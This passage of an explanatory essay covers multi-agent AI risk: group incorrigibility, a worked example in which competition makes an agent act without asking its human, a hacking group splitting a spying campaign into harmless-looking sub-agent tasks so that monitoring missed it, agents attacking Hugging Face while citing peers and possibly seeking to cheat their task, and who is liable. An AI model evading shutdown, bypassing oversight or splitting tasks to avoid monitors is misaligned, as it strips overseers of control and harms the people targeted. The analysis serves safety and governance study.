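Developers mostly test agents one at a time. Anderson argues that this misses an important kind of risk, because a group may lack the safety properties of its members. For example, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, whom Anderson cites, show that a group of agents can be incorrigible even when each agent is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction or shutdown by people.

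The twelve agents that replace each other are a simple example of how this could happen. Each stops as soon as the employee tells it to, so each would pass a shutdown test, but the employee can't stop the group by telling agents to stop one at a time.

Competition could have a similar effect. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models corrigibility as a game between two agents that can always ask a human for supervision. It builds on an earlier idea that an agent has a reason to defer to people if it is uncertain about what they want.

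Suppose an agent thinks an action has a 70% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 30% chance of losing 10. Acting without asking is worth 4 points on average. If the agent asks first and the owner always answers correctly, it acts only in the good cases, which is worth 7 points on average, so it asks. Now add a second agent that takes the opportunity half the time while the first is waiting. Asking is then worth only 3.5 points, so the first agent does better by acting at once, even though its goals and uncertainty haven't changed.

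Dable-Heath and colleagues also study a case in which one agent defends against an adversary. They derive what the defender must believe about the game and about human rationality to remain corrigible. This suggests that a developer can't establish an agent's corrigibility without considering which other agents it will meet.

Monitoring that works for single agents can also fail for groups. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate sub-agents. Anthropic's monitoring missed the overall purpose. In a case like this, a halt that depends on one agent looking dangerous might never begin. Anderson also cites a study by Shen and others in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

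When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, some of them cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that the agents that joined in may already have been looking for ways to cheat on their task, so their peers' actions may have been more an excuse than a motive.

Bad behaviour won't necessarily spread through a group. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied the spread of misaligned ideas between agents and found the risk easy to mitigate at present, though Anderson suggests this may be partly because ideas that would spread in real groups are hard to simulate. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler form of spread, in which agents pass on associations that don't appear in the plain meaning of their messages. Anderson expects this form to be much harder to filter.

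Agents can also calm a group down, as the Mythos 5 agents usually did in Anthropic's three-way conflict. This can help, but an owner shouldn't rely on it alone to stop a chain reaction, because older models often kept fighting.

A group can even be safer than its members. Suppose three agents can each halt a job, and each notices a problem 60% of the time. At least one will notice it about 94% of the time if they judge independently, but only 60% of the time if they are copies of one model and always notice or miss the same things. Anderson recommends running monitors on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families.

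The argument that safety doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups is convincing as a warning about what individual tests can prove, but much weaker as a prediction that groups will be dangerous. A developer can investigate a particular group by halting all of it in the middle of a realistic task and counting the actions that still occur over the next minute, hour and day. The longer periods matter because a scheduled job may not run until the following morning.

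### Who answers for the harm

Responsibility was simple to assign in the Knight case because a single company owned every part of the loop. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires firms with direct market access to have controls on their orders. Nobody had to decide whether the technician, the old function or the missing counter was most to blame.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the agents belong to different owners. A common test is whether the harm would have happened without a particular party. In the loop between A and B, removing either agent ends the exchange, so under this test both owners are responsible for all of it. If 500 agents overload a server that would have failed with 400, removing any one of them changes nothing, so under the same test nobody is responsible.

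One might treat the group itself as the responsible party. Law and philosophy already do this for corporations, as *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) explains. French argued in 1979 that a corporation is an agent distinct from its members because it has an internal structure for making decisions. A team of agents with a planner, assigned roles and a shared budget might resemble a corporation, but A and B don't, since they only answer each other's messages. Even if a group did qualify, it would have no money of its own to pay compensation, so the claim would have to pass to an owner.

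The rule applied to Knight suggests a more practical approach: decide in advance who must stop a loop. A company that lets agents into a shared system could require each owner to set a spending limit, name someone who can be reached at any hour, and obey any order to halt. An owner who ignored such an order would be responsible for the harm that followed, even if nobody could establish whose agent had started the chain. The company would be responsible if it had no way to give the order.

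Stopping a chain reaction does not undo the harm done before anyone could reasonably have stepped in. The agents' owners could share the financial cost of that harm in advance through insurance, or divide it afterwards according to how many actions each agent took. The second method would be crude, because a single message from one agent may have set off a thousand replies from another.
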